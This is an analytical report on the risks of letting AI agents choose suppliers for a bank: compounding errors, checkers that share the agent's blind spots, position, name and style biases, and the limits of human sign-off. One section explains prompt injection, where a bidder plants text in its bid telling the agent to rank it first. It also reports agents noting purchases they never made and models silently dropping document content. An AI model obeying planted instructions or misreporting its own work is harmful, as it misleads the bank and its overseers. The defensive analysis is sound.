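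The checker catches far fewer flawed purchases if it tends to make the same mistakes as the agent. A mistake that a maker and a checker both make for the same reason, and that the check therefore misses, is called a common-mode error. If half of the 57 flawed purchases contain common-mode errors, the checker misses all of those, about 28, and about 3 of the others. About 31 flawed purchases get through, and the checker's catch rate is 45% instead of 90%.

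| Assumptions | Flawed purchases left, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| 12 steps at 99%, no checker | 57 |
| The checker catches 90% of flawed purchases | 6 |
| The checker catches 90%, but half are common-mode and it misses them all | 31 |
| The same, but it catches 99% of the others | 29 |
| It catches 90% of the others, but only a quarter are common-mode | 18 |
| 12 steps at 99.9%, no checker | 6 |

When half the errors are common-mode, meaning the agent and the checker both make them, making the checker better at catching the rest hardly helps. Raising its catch rate for those other errors from 90% to 99% prevents about 2 mistaken purchases a year, while halving the share of common-mode errors prevents about 13. A bank choosing a checker should therefore care more about how much its mistakes differ from the agent's than about its accuracy alone.

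All of these inputs are invented, and some of the assumptions make the results too high while others make them too low. The steps probably don't fail independently, because a badly scanned bid is likely to cause several errors in one file. The errors would then affect fewer purchases, so the estimate of 57 flawed purchases would be too high. But the steps also won't be equally reliable. If one of the 12 is only 90% reliable and the others are 99% reliable, the number of flawed purchases rises to 97.

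The calculation also counts errors that do no harm. If the agent had wrongly given A 10 points for an expired certificate, A would still have come last. People will correct other errors later, for example when a lawyer asks B for its latest certificate before signing. The bank could easily end up with the wrong supplier in only a small fraction of the 57 purchases.

The assumptions about the checker probably err in both directions too. Assuming that it misses every common-mode error is too pessimistic, because a language model can give a different answer on a second try. The 90% figure is optimistic for a checker that never opens the bids.

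57 is an average, and a real bank's errors may not be spread evenly. If the agent misreads one auditor's certificate layout, it may do so for every supplier that auditor certified. Other banks using the same model could make the same mistake. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) cites several international bodies, including the Financial Stability Board, that have raised correlated model behaviour as a risk to the financial system.

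### How consistent the models are

A reliability of 99% per step may be too high or too low, depending on the step. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. To measure consistency, the researchers estimated how often a model would answer all four variants correctly on four tries each, which requires 16 correct answers in a row.

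The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. On the consistency measure they averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Small differences between models grew when they had to be right every time, with Claude Opus 5.5 going from about 7 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try to 29 points behind.

The kinds of mistakes the models made matter for B's certificate. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and reading text in images was among the models' weaker skills. In 40% of the failures that an AI judge examined, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element, like a wrong digit in a year. Longer reasoning helped a lot with text and symbols but little with vision. An agent may therefore be much more reliable with a typed contract than with a scan.

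Banks can't use these percentages as error rates for their own documents, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong, and most certificates are easier to read than a picture full of overlapping objects. The test also gives no reason to assume that people are more accurate overall, since people working alone without tools got 91% of the original questions right, fewer than the best models did on one try.

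### Longer tasks

An agent choosing a supplier has to find the relevant facts and use them correctly several steps later. *APEX-Accounting* is closer to this than a series of short questions is. Accounting experts wrote its 160 month-end tasks, which are set in 10 invented companies and need an average of seven or eight files each. Nine models attempted every task eight times. The best, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the experts' grading criteria. No model got more than 2.6% of the tasks completely right in all eight attempts, or more than 21.5% completely right in at least one.

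Benchek and colleagues made the test deliberately hard. They chose tasks on which three earlier models had scored badly, and they count a task as completely right only if the answer meets every criterion, about 14 on average. Newer models have also replaced the ones they tested in July 2026. The scores are therefore a poor guide to how often a purchasing agent would pick the wrong firm, but the failures are informative.

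The researchers classified the failures in 74 low-scoring attempts by the three best models. Most were failures of reasoning, and none involved using a tool wrongly. The models often found the right documents and calculated the right intermediate figures, but then used the wrong source or authorisation in a later step. In one case, Claude Fable 5 accepted a programme director's report as a donor's written permission and released $15,000 that the donor had restricted. A purchasing agent would make a similar mistake if it accepted a sentence in B's sales pitch as proof of certification.

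In seven of the 74 cases, a model either forgot information or worked out a correct result and later dropped or contradicted it. A bank that checked only the agent's table of extracted facts would miss this kind of error, because the agent could enter the right expiry date for B and still award the 10 points.

*Evaluating Accounting Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a related pattern in exam-style problems. Models did well on basic calculations, but their accuracy dropped as the chain of reasoning got longer and intermediate errors compounded.

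Errors can also build up in a document that an agent edits repeatedly. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, gave 19 models pairs of editing tasks in which the second task undoes the first. For example, a model would split an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense and then merge them back in date order. After ten round trips, a perfect model would return the original document. The three best models lost an average of 25% of the content, mostly through a few severe errors that they didn't report.

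The best model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, preserved 96.8% of the content after one round trip and 80.9% after ten. Losing the same share of the remaining content each time would have left 72%, so the damage grew more slowly than simple compounding would predict. Still, a bank that tested the agent on one edit would have seen little wrong with it. Four of the models did slightly worse when given tools for handling files. These models are now several generations old, and a supplier file might not go through 20 rewrites, but it makes sense to keep the original bids where the agent can't edit them.

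### Why a second agent may miss the same error

Having a second agent check the first may not help much if both use the same model. In *Humanity's First Exam*, GPT-6.2 Astra gave the right answer 97.8% of the time on one try. Counting a question as solved if any of four tries succeeded raised the figure only to 97.9%, so when the model got a question wrong, it nearly always got it wrong on every try.

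The weaker models were less predictable. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall in consistency came from questions that a model failed on all six attempts, and the rest came from questions it sometimes got right. This matches only by coincidence the invented bank's assumption that half of errors are common-mode, and the share for real supplier documents could be quite different.

Failing one question, however, only weakly predicted that a model would fail the other three in the same family, even though they required the same skill. A checker that uses the same model might therefore do better if it saw the certificate in a different form, such as the text stored in the file instead of a picture of the page. Kelly and colleagues didn't test this.

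A second agent is also a weak check if it receives only the first one's summary. If it gets the score sheet and the recommendation for B, it can confirm that 82 is the highest score and that the points add up, but it can't discover that the certificate has expired. Using a better model wouldn't help, because it would still lack the certificate. When the bank does provide the certificate, it should still withhold the first agent's answer until the second has recorded its own reading, for the same reason that the bank's human evaluators mark bids before they meet.

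The best-known trial of one agent supervising another is Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025). Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs let a Claude model run a shop in Anthropic's office, where it found suppliers, set prices and sold snacks and other goods to staff. The first phase lasted about a month and lost money. For the second phase, later that year, they used newer models and added a manager agent called Seymour Cash to make the shopkeeper more disciplined.

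The manager rejected more than a hundred requests to treat customers leniently, but approved about eight times as many. Discounts fell by about 80%, while refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Some of the approved requests may have been reasonable, so the approval rate alone doesn't show how many mistakes the manager missed. Anthropic concluded that the manager shared many of the shopkeeper's blind spots, which is unsurprising since both ran on the same model. In one case, an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee pointed out that American law bans onion futures.

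Business improved in the second phase, and Anthropic credits much of this to forcing the shopkeeper agent to follow procedures. Before answering a request for a new product, the agent had to check the price and delivery time with its research tools. Its quoted prices and delivery times went up but became more realistic. This check worked better than the manager's approval, probably because it made the agent look up new information.

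Andon Labs has since put agents in charge of shops and cafés, with a lead agent directing others that handle tasks such as procurement. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the company's co-founder, Lukas Petersson, doubts people could run the vending machine much better. But in a trial with about 25 journalists, one of the company's agents lost track of several orders and noted purchases it hadn't made. It then ordered everything the night before the journalists' conference. A supervising agent that read only those notes would have found the purchases recorded as complete.

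The company's shop in San Francisco has had less success. By September 2026, its funds had fallen from $100,000 to $60,000, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), which relays press reports. The shop's agent repeatedly mistook an electrical cover in photos of the floor for a loose coaster and asked an employee to pick it up. The employee could see the mistake by looking at the floor, but another copy of the agent would probably have made the same mistake.

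Agents do much better in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a simulation in which a model runs a vending business for a year, including finding suppliers and negotiating with them. GPT-6 Astra started with $500 and finished with an average of $15,514 over five runs. This is good evidence that an agent can keep working towards a goal over thousands of messages. But the score is the final bank balance, so a model can make many mistakes and earn the money back on later sales, whereas the invented bank makes one choice and depends on it for three years.

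### Comparing the remedies

The most direct remedy is to go back to the source documents. A second reader opens B's certificate, writes down the expiry date and compares it with the agent's table. The checkpoint could also ask the issuing auditor for the date, which would help even if B had altered the document. These checks take time, which the bank hoped to save by using an agent, so it will want to limit them to facts that matter.

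A person may be a particularly useful second reader for scans. Kelly and colleagues found that people tended to get wrong the kinds of questions that models got right, and vice versa. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always solved, and did well at reading text in images, which the models got wrong more often. A person and a model are therefore less likely than two models to make the same error, at least if the person opens the certificate.

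Fixed-rule checks require fewer resources. An ordinary program can add up the scores and compare a contract's price with the bid. If the agent has entered the wrong expiry date, comparing it with the closing date won't reveal the mistake, as at the checkpoint. But the program can also check whether the entries are consistent with each other. Suppose certificates of this kind always run for three years. If the agent enters the correct issue date and an expiry date four years later, the program can flag the mistake without reading the certificate.

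Laban and colleagues wrote software to check documents for damage. For each type of document, the software broke the text into parts, such as the ingredients and quantities in a recipe, and compared them with the original. When they used GPT 5.4 to judge the damage instead, its scores matched the software's only moderately. The drawback of the software is that somebody has to write the rules for each type of document.

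Models can be good checkers when they are given criteria for a correct answer. In *APEX-Accounting*, an AI grader using the experts' criteria agreed with human experts 97.1% of the time. The bank could give a checker the certificate and similarly specific questions, such as whether the certificate covers the payment-screening service and expires after 30 June. Answering those questions is much easier than reading a recommendation and deciding whether anything is wrong with it.

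A different model is usually a better checker than a second copy of the same one, but its errors won't be independent of the first model's. In one family of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant but got most of the others right. Benchek and colleagues also found errors that models from different companies shared. When asked about a company's property, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both reported the floor area of one new lease as the company's total. Some documents are confusing, and changing the model doesn't make them clearer.

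The bank could plant errors in old purchase files and count how many get past both the agent and the checker. *FinBalance* (2026) uses a similar method for accounting. Its software generates sets of documents with 23 kinds of deliberate contradiction and calculates the correct accounts from a fixed ledger, so the right answers are known in advance. The bank would learn more by testing two or three candidate checkers with planted errors than by comparing their separate accuracy scores.

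The last remedy is to make the agent stop when evidence is missing. If B's bid contains no certificate, the agent should leave the date blank, award no points and ask for the document, rather than rely on B's claim to have one. A bank can't count on the agent to do this, because in *Humanity's First Exam* models declined to give a definite answer in only 4% of their wrong responses. The bank should therefore enforce the rule outside the agent, for example with a score sheet that rejects any security points entered without a page reference and a copy of the relevant line.

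This rule wouldn't have caught the error in B's certificate, because the certificate was there and the agent misread it. It would help if the bank also stopped the purchase whenever two readings disagreed. But if there are too many stops, staff will start clearing them without looking, as they will when they receive 30 queries a day.

To keep the work manageable, the bank could recalculate the result without each important fact in turn, and check the source only for facts whose removal changes the winner, such as B's certificate. It should do the same for facts that counted against C, because the agent could also have picked the wrong firm by missing a page in C's bid.

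## How suppliers and their documents can sway the choice

The misread date on B's certificate was an honest error, and a different blurred digit might have helped C instead. Agents can also have systematic preferences, such as giving slightly higher marks to the bid they read first or to bids in a particular style. Such a preference skews the marks in the same way in every purchase, whether or not any bidder knows about it. Manipulation is deliberate, as when a bidder writes something into its bid to win points its product doesn't deserve.

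The bank has to deal with these problems separately, because checking the certificate again does nothing about an agent's taste in prose.

Appealing to an agent's preferences can be hard to distinguish from manipulating it. Suppose supplier B learns that agents reward bids that repeat the wording of the request for proposals, and hires a writer to do that. Every claim in the bid is still true, and suppliers have long written this way for human readers, so most banks would tolerate it, though they would treat an invented certificate as fraud.

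### A bid is both evidence and untrusted input

The bank needs B's bid to evaluate B, because it contains the price, the promised accuracy and the terms B is willing to sign, but B wrote the bid to win $9 million. *Business Arena* (2026), a simulated marketplace for testing agents, includes suppliers that overstate their quality or understate their delivery times, and the buyer finds out only after ordering. The invented bank might not discover that B had exaggerated its matching accuracy until a payment to a listed name got through.

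Exaggeration works on people too, but agents have an additional weakness. A language model receives both its instructions and the documents it reads as text, so it has to work out from context which text is an instruction, and it sometimes gets this wrong. A bidder could therefore add text to its documents telling the agent to rank that bidder first, an attack known as prompt injection. The bank's staff may never notice the text, especially if they read only the agent's summary.

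In *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), Microsoft researchers built a simulated market where customers' agents looked for restaurants or contractors, messaged the businesses' agents and paid for an order. Some businesses' descriptions contained fake credentials, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors or instructions aimed at the customer's agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost completely unaffected. GPT-4o and two small open models often sent all their payments to the business that had planted instructions, and the small models also paid more to businesses with fake credentials.

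These models are now more than a year old, and newer ones may resist planted instructions better. Because resistance varied so much between models, a bank should test the model it plans to use by planting its own instructions in old bids and checking how the model responds.

The bank can also limit the damage from text planted in a bid. If the agent reads each bid in a separate session, text in one supplier's bid can't lower another's score. If the agent that reads bids can't send award letters, planted text can at worst produce a wrong score, which someone can still correct. The bank can also compare the text the agent received with what a person sees on the page, and set aside any bid where the two differ.

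### Which bid comes first

In the Microsoft market, the timing of offers distorted agents' choices the most. Bansal and colleagues found that agents chose the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time. Even at its least affected, GPT-4.1 took the first offer in 60% of cases and the third in 13%. The agents seem to have settled for the first acceptable offer instead of comparing several. A business's position in search results had little effect on the leading models, which chose each of three identical businesses about equally often.

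A bank that sets a closing date for bids avoids most of this problem, because the agent receives all four together and no supplier gains by answering quickly. The problem could return if the bank let the agent negotiate with the bidders by message.

In another experiment, a product's position on the page strongly affected whether AI agents chose it. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop that displayed eight products in two rows. They randomly varied the positions, prices, ratings and labels, creating 500 versions for each of eight kinds of product. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all favoured the top row, but they favoured different columns. A product that Claude Sonnet 4 chose 4.5% of the time in the bottom right corner was chosen about five times as often in the middle of the top row.

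Telling the models to ignore position made little difference, and position still affected their choices when the researchers replaced the page with a text list. When Gemini 2.5 Flash went from a preview version to its official release, its preference switched from the bottom row to the top. A bank that had corrected for the preview version's preference would then have been correcting in the wrong direction.

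Work on newer models suggests that order matters much less when an agent sees all the evidence. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) gave ten models questions about invented facts, with short documents supporting either the right answer or a wrong one. When the models received all the evidence in full, Xiao and Yu detected no effect of order in nine of the ten. In another set-up, the models had to search for documents and choose which to open, with only three actions allowed. Listing the misleading document first then raised the rate at which Claude Opus 5 adopted the wrong answer by 26 percentage points, and the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol by 45.5 points.

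The two models went wrong in different ways. When the misleading document came first, Opus 5 never adopted the wrong answer in the 58 trials where it opened the document supporting the right one. GPT-5.6 Sol opened that document nearly every time but still adopted the wrong answer in 69% of those trials. Requiring the agent to open every bid would therefore help with Opus 5 but do little for GPT-5.6 Sol.

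The bank should give its agent all four bids in full instead of letting it search a folder. This may not be enough, because the documents in the experiment were typically under 20 words long, and an agent given several hundred pages may still search within the bids. The experiment's two set-ups also differed in ways other than whether the model had to search.

A payments manager who mentions in the agent's instructions that supplier B looks strongest could also sway the choice without meaning to. When the user suggested a wrong answer at the start, GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell by 42 points, while Opus 5's hardly changed.

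Even the order of the scoring criteria can affect the marks. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports that when AI judges marked several criteria at once, their marks varied with a criterion's position in the list in 58 of 60 tests. If the invented bank moved price above matching accuracy on its score sheet, the marks for accuracy might change.

### Names, labels and polished prose

Allouah and colleagues also randomly assigned labels to some products in the mock shop. An "Overall Pick" label raised a product's chance of selection from 10% to between 20% and 43%, depending on the model, while a "Sponsored" label lowered it to 8% or 9%. The equivalent in a bid might be an industry award or a quotation from an analyst. An award can be evidence of quality, but the bank's score sheet has no points for awards, so an award could affect the score only if the agent changed its marks for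 something else.

The influence of such a claim can be measured in money. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) offered models two matched products, added a sentence such as a best-seller claim to one of them, and raised its price until the models chose it only half the time. At equal prices, six kinds of added sentence each won at least 95% of choices, but a price increase of only 1.6% was enough to offset one kind, while another took 21.4%. The products were headphones and coffee machines, and most of the models were older ones such as GPT-4o, so the percentages don't carry over to bank software. The invented bank could still use the method by adding an award to an old bid and seeing how much more the bidder could charge before losing.

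A supplier's name can matter more than a small difference in quality. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) had 12 models search for products, hotels and academic papers, and worked out which websites each model favoured when two items met the same requirements. They then looked at pairs in which one item met one fewer requirement and the model chose only one of the two. The model chose the worse item 68% of the time when it came from a favoured site and the better item came from a disfavoured one, but only 2% of the time when the sites were reversed. Hiding the names and filling in information missing from the listings each weakened the preference. A little-known bidder may therefore lose more than a famous one if it leaves a question unanswered.

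In *AI-AI Bias* (2024, published in PNAS in 2025), Laurito, Davis and colleagues asked five models to choose between two descriptions of the same product, academic paper or film, one written by a person and one by a model. The models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, compared with 36% for human judges.

Żatuchin (2026) re-analysed the same data in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* and found no detectable sign that models favoured their own writing over other models' writing. The estimated advantage was about 2 percentage points, too small to distinguish from chance, and the data would almost certainly have revealed an advantage of 5 points. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and has a commercial interest in the question. If the result holds for bids, B wouldn't need to know which model the bank uses, because the same model-friendly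 text would appeal to any of them.

The five models in that study all date from 2024 or earlier. For newer models, the closest evidence comes from hiring. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026), 11 models wrote cover letters for the same candidates and nine models scored them out of 10, producing 414,000 evaluations. Letters by the most favoured model gained an average of 0.45 points when evaluators saw only the letter, but the largest gain fell to 0.12 when they also saw the candidate's CV. Some models favoured their own letters, unlike in Żatuchin's re-analysis.

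Even so, which model wrote a candidate's letter could decide whether they made the shortlist. In the worst pairing, about two of 25 strong candidates lost their places to weaker ones for this reason, and a similar number lost theirs through ordinary variation in the scores. Staying close to the job advertisement raised a letter's score the most, so B might do well to echo the request for proposals. Every letter came from a model, so the experiment can't show whether current models still prefer machine-written text to human writing.

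Together, the 2026 studies suggest that more complete evidence weakens these preferences without removing them, so a bidder's style will probably matter most where the bank has the least hard evidence. In the sanctions purchase, style is therefore more likely to sway the marks for matching accuracy than those for price.

### Testing for a two-point shift

Suppose B's certificate had been current and A's bid had been equally good, so that both deserved 82 points, with C and D still behind. Suppose also that the agent adds two points to whichever bid it reads first. This is a modest assumption, since the gains that Pagan and colleagues measured would be worth roughly one to five points on a 100-point scale.

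Supplier A wins by 84 to 82 if the agent opens the files in alphabetical order, but Supplier B wins by the same score if someone renames the files so that B's comes first. Either way, the chief operating officer would see a narrow but clear winner, with nothing in the file to show that the result of the $9 million contract depended on how the files were named.

The bank can check whether file order affected the scores by running the evaluation again with the files in a different order. Four bids have 24 possible orders, but four orders are enough to put every bid in every position once: ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC. Song and colleagues rotated their search results the same way. Averaging the four sets of scores gives each bid the same benefit from being first.

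Changing the order in which the agent reads the bids won't remove a preference for polished prose. If one supplier hires a professional writer and the agent gives its bid two extra points for the writing, the bid keeps those points in every order. To detect this, the bank can have a model rewrite all the bids in the same plain style, then have the agent score them again.

| Evaluation (invented scores) | A | B | Result |
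|---|---|---|---|
| A's file first | 84 | 82 | A wins |
| B's file first | 82 | 84 | B wins |
| Average of the four rotations | 82.5 | 82.5 | Tie |
| The same average after B hires a writer | 82.5 | 84.5 | B wins |
| The same average with all bids in one plain style | 82.5 | 82.5 | Tie |

The rewriting could introduce errors, since Laban and colleagues found that models damage documents as they edit them. An ordinary program should check that every price, date and percentage is unchanged. The bank could instead require bidders to answer in a fixed form with short fields, though it might then miss something that a bidder could only explain at length.

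Another version of the test removes the bidders' names, along with product names, logos and client lists that would identify them. The bank can do this when the agent scores accuracy and support, but not during due diligence, when the agent has to know whose accounts and owners it is checking. If a bidder's score drops when its name is removed, the agent may have been rewarding the bidder's reputation. The evaluators should then decide whether that reputation is relevant to the purchase.

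The bank also needs to know how much the scores vary between identical runs. If A's score has a standard deviation of two points across such runs, the bank can't detect a two-point effect of order from a single pair. With about eight runs in each order, the effect would be twice the standard error, and the bank could begin to distinguish it from chance. Eight runs of each rotation, for the original bids, the bids without names and the rewritten bids, come to 96 evaluations, which is feasible for an agent but would be impractical for a human panel. For smaller purchases, the bank could run the tests on a set of old bids and repeat them whenever the model changes.

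The agent can also compare bids in pairs. *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (2025) recommends this for research proposals, because deciding which of two is better is easier than giving each an absolute score. Four bids make six pairs, or 12 comparisons if the agent sees each pair in both orders. If it prefers whichever bid comes first in both orders, the bank can treat the two as tied.

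The bank should decide beforehand how to handle a tie, for example by choosing the lower price or sending both bids to the panel. If it decides afterwards, whoever runs the tests can repeat them until their preferred supplier wins.

### When many banks use the same model

A small preference could have larger consequences if many banks share it. If 20 banks choose independently among the same four equally good firms, each firm will win about five contracts. If the banks all use the same agent and it gives B's prose two extra points, B wins all 20. No bank has made a bad choice, but a failure at B would now interrupt sanctions screening at all 20 banks at once.

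This argument uses invented numbers. The closest measurement comes from a simulation of road freight in *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), in which 50 buying agents chose among 20 carriers every day for 30 days. On the first day, the three most popular carriers received between 62% and 96% of the agents' first choices. By the end, the top three had about 42%, compared with 18% if the agents had chosen at random.

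Using several companies' models may not help much. In each simulated market, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had the same most common first choice on the first day, and mixing the three had no clearly detectable effect on concentration. Song and colleagues found similar agreement about websites. Of the 12 that appeared most often in their searches, only two were favoured by some models and avoided by others. Allouah and colleagues found more variety. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one fitness watch 45% of the time, while the other two models each chose it about 25% of the time.

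Agreement isn't always a sign of bias. In one of the freight markets, the favourite was the cheapest of the highly reliable carriers, and sensible human buyers might have agreed on it too.

Demand in the freight market spread out mainly because popular carriers ran out of trucks. Telling the agents how much capacity each carrier had left reduced concentration by about a third. A software firm, however, can take on another bank without turning one away, and a bank that has signed a three-year contract won't reconsider its choice the next day. Concentration might therefore last longer among software suppliers than among carriers, although the simulation didn't test this.

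Some theorists think the general worry about shared algorithms is exaggerated. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that shared algorithms don't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in the kind of hiring market it models. That result doesn't cover what happens when one widely used supplier fails. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) points out that firms may use the same advice differently. For example, drug companies with the same algorithm wouldn't all pursue its top-ranked compound, because only one could patent it. Banks have no such reason to avoid each other's suppliers.

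Banks' choices of supplier will vary somewhat because their systems, budgets and existing contracts differ, but how much is unknown. Measuring this variation would require data on which suppliers a large group of banks chose before and after they started using agents, and which models those agents ran on.

### How human buyers compare

Defenders of agents can reply that human buyers are hardly neutral either, since salespeople take them to dinner, lobby their bosses and offer them jobs. Human evaluators also disagree a lot. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.242 between the scores of individual grant reviewers, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and 0.381 between members of the panels that judged the preselected proposals. The report on research facilities adds that reviewers judge a proposal differently depending on which ones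 they have already read.

This is a good reply to anyone who compares agents with an ideal buyer. But reviewers disagree partly at random, and a panel averages some of that out. Every copy of a model has the same preference, so averaging more copies doesn't remove it. Prose style is the only preference for which models and people have been directly compared, and the older models were much more biased towards machine-written text than people were. Allouah and colleagues didn't test people in their shop, so their results can't show whether position affects agents more than people.

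Suppliers can't win over an agent with dinners, which is an advantage. They can still win over the people who write the criteria and approve the award, and will probably focus more on them once there are fewer human evaluators. Agents are also much easier to test than human panels, since a bank can run an agent 96 times on the same bids, while a panel would remember the bids from one round to the next.

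Researchers could test whether the order of bids, suppliers' names and writing style sway agents more than they sway ordinary purchasing panels. They would write pairs of bids and have experts agree beforehand whether one was better or the two were equal. They would then give the same pairs to agents and panels, vary the order, names and polish at random, and count how often the better bid won. Gifts and lobbying are harder to study this way. For those, a large bank could introduce agents first in randomly chosen departments, then compare departments by the prices they paid, how well their suppliers performed over the following three years, and how often the winners appeared in the bank's register of gifts.

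## When human approval is a real check

The agent may misread a date or favour the bidder with the most polished prose, but its award of the sanctions purchase to B takes effect only if the chief operating officer signs it. Human approval, also called sign-off, is a named person's decision to let a proposed action take effect. A bank will naturally offer it as the answer to anything that goes wrong earlier, arguing that signing is deciding and so the person who signed the award made the decision.

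The first premise is true of B's award, and the second is true in one sense. The signature commits the bank to $9 million and may make the signer personally liable, even if the signer has read nothing. But the bank also wants the signer to catch mistakes, and that can happen only if the decision depends on the signer's own view of the evidence. If the chief operating officer would have signed an equally tidy file that named D, the third-best bidder, the agent chose the supplier, even though the officer authorised the purchase.

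When one agent does the work of the specialists who used to check suppliers' documents, the executive's signature is the only human check on the choice. Executives can fairly say that they have always relied on other people's word when signing, but a quick signature was good enough when specialists had already checked the documents.

### What an approver needs

*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), which came out of a workshop of 30 experts in Valencia in March 2026, gives a more demanding account of oversight. Under this account, the responsible person needs enough power to intervene, enough access to understand the situation, the authority to act, and procedures to follow when something looks wrong. For a supplier award, these requirements are fairly mundane.

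The approver needs access to the sources. Jenkins and colleagues point out that a supervisor may see only an agent's final output, even when the important event happened earlier, in a search or a delegated task. The chief operating officer should be able to open B's certificate and all four bids from the file. If the bank rents its agent from a software vendor, the vendor may hold the logs, so the bank should settle in the contract how its approvers get them.

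Having enough time to check the agent's work matters just as much. Reading its summary might take ten minutes, while checking the facts that put supplier B ahead of supplier C might take half a day. An executive with fifteen minutes between meetings has time to read the summary but not to check the facts behind it.

It is harder to ensure that the approver is competent to judge the evidence. The chief operating officer can check an expiry date, but probably can't tell whether B's test results support its claims about matching names. A compliance specialist could review that part and sign for it separately. Without that review, human approval doesn't check the largest item in the score, worth up to 40 points.

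The approver also needs to be able to refuse, which requires a usable alternative, such as a documented runner-up, and that nobody has already told the recommended supplier it has won. Refusing must also be safe for the approver. A manager who sends files back soon gets a reputation for causing delays, whereas one who approves a poor supplier may hear nothing about it for two years and can then blame the agent's recommendation. The bank could allow time for one refusal in every purchasing timetable, so that refusing once doesn't make the purchase late.

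### How many flaws an approver can find

The invented bank's agent handled 500 purchases a year, and 57 of its recommendations contained an error. Suppose 30% of those errors show in the agent's summary, for example because the points don't add up or the price exceeds the budget, and the approver spots 80% of the errors that show. About 17 of the 57 are then visible, the approver catches about 14, and the other 43 flawed recommendations pass. The recommendation of B is one of them, because the summary lists the certificate as valid.

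| Errors that show in the file | Visible errors the approver spots | Caught | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 80% | 14 | 43 |
| 30% | 50%, because the approver is tired | 9 | 48 |
| 30% | 100% | 17 | 40 |
| 70%, because the file includes source pages for decisive facts | 80% | 32 | 25 |

An approver who read summaries perfectly would catch only about three more errors than an ordinary approver who reads only summaries. An ordinary approver who is given the source pages catches 18 more. Training approvers to concentrate is therefore a poor investment until the bank gives them those pages.

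The approver will also question some sound recommendations. If this happens with 5% of the other 443, the approver will raise 22 unfounded queries a year alongside the 14 justified ones. The purchasing staff will notice that three in five queries are unfounded, and may start to treat the approver as a nuisance.

These shares are guesses, but a bank could measure its own by checking how many known errors from past purchases a careful reader could have found using only the summary.

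### Approval, monitoring and later review

People use "human in the loop" for arrangements that differ in what happens if the person does nothing. When an award needs approval, it doesn't take effect until someone approves it. Under live monitoring, the agent continues unless someone stops it. In a later review, someone checks the award after it has taken effect.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues for supervising an agent while it works, because reviewing outputs alone doesn't reliably catch AI systems' errors and tests before deployment can't cover every sequence of actions a flexible agent might take. Someone watching the purchasing agent might notice that it never opened one of C's annexes. But nobody will watch attentively while software reads several hundred pages, and one misread digit would be easy to miss.

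A pause halfway through is more practical. The agent extracts the facts from the bids and stops. A person then checks the decisive facts against the documents before any scoring begins, while the error about B is still just one wrong date in a table.

Unlike approval, later review doesn't hold anyone up, and the reviewer can use evidence that didn't exist at the time of approval, such as how many payments B's software has wrongly held. But by then B already has its contract. In SAFR, the Singapore checkpoint design, "escalate" sends an action for human approval, while "observe" lets it go ahead, subject to later review.

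### Citibank's payment to Revlon's lenders

Banks often add a second or third approver for risky actions. In August 2020, Citibank had three, and they approved a transfer of about $900 million that none of them intended. The events are unusually well documented because the bank sued to recover the money. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, describes them in *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022), mostly following the trial judge's findings.

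Citibank administered a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, collecting Revlon's payments and passing them on to the lenders. On 11 August, some lenders were exchanging their share of the loan for a share in a new one. Revlon decided to pay all the lenders the interest they had earned so far, about $7.8 million. The remaining principal, about $894 million, wasn't due for another three years.

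The easiest, and perhaps the only, way to do this in Citibank's loan software, Flexcube, was to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan. Because Flexcube sent payments out by default, staff then had to direct the principal to a "wash account", an internal account that keeps the money inside the bank. The manual's instructions were to tick three boxes, labelled "front", "fund" and "principal", and enter the wash account's number beside each.

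Citibank's "six-eye" procedure required a maker to enter the payment, a checker to verify it and an approver to give final consent. The maker and checker worked in India for a contractor, Wipro, and the approver was a senior Citibank manager in Delaware. The maker ticked only the "principal" box, which all three believed was enough. The checker reviewed the entry and emailed the approver that the principal was set to wash. The approver replied, "Looks good, please proceed. Principal is going to wash."

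As the checker released the payment, Flexcube displayed a warning that funds would leave the bank and asked whether to continue. The warning didn't give an amount. Because the interest was supposed to leave the bank, the checker clicked yes. Screenshots taken that evening listed both the interest and the $894 million as paid, but the maker assumed that the larger sum had gone to the wash account.

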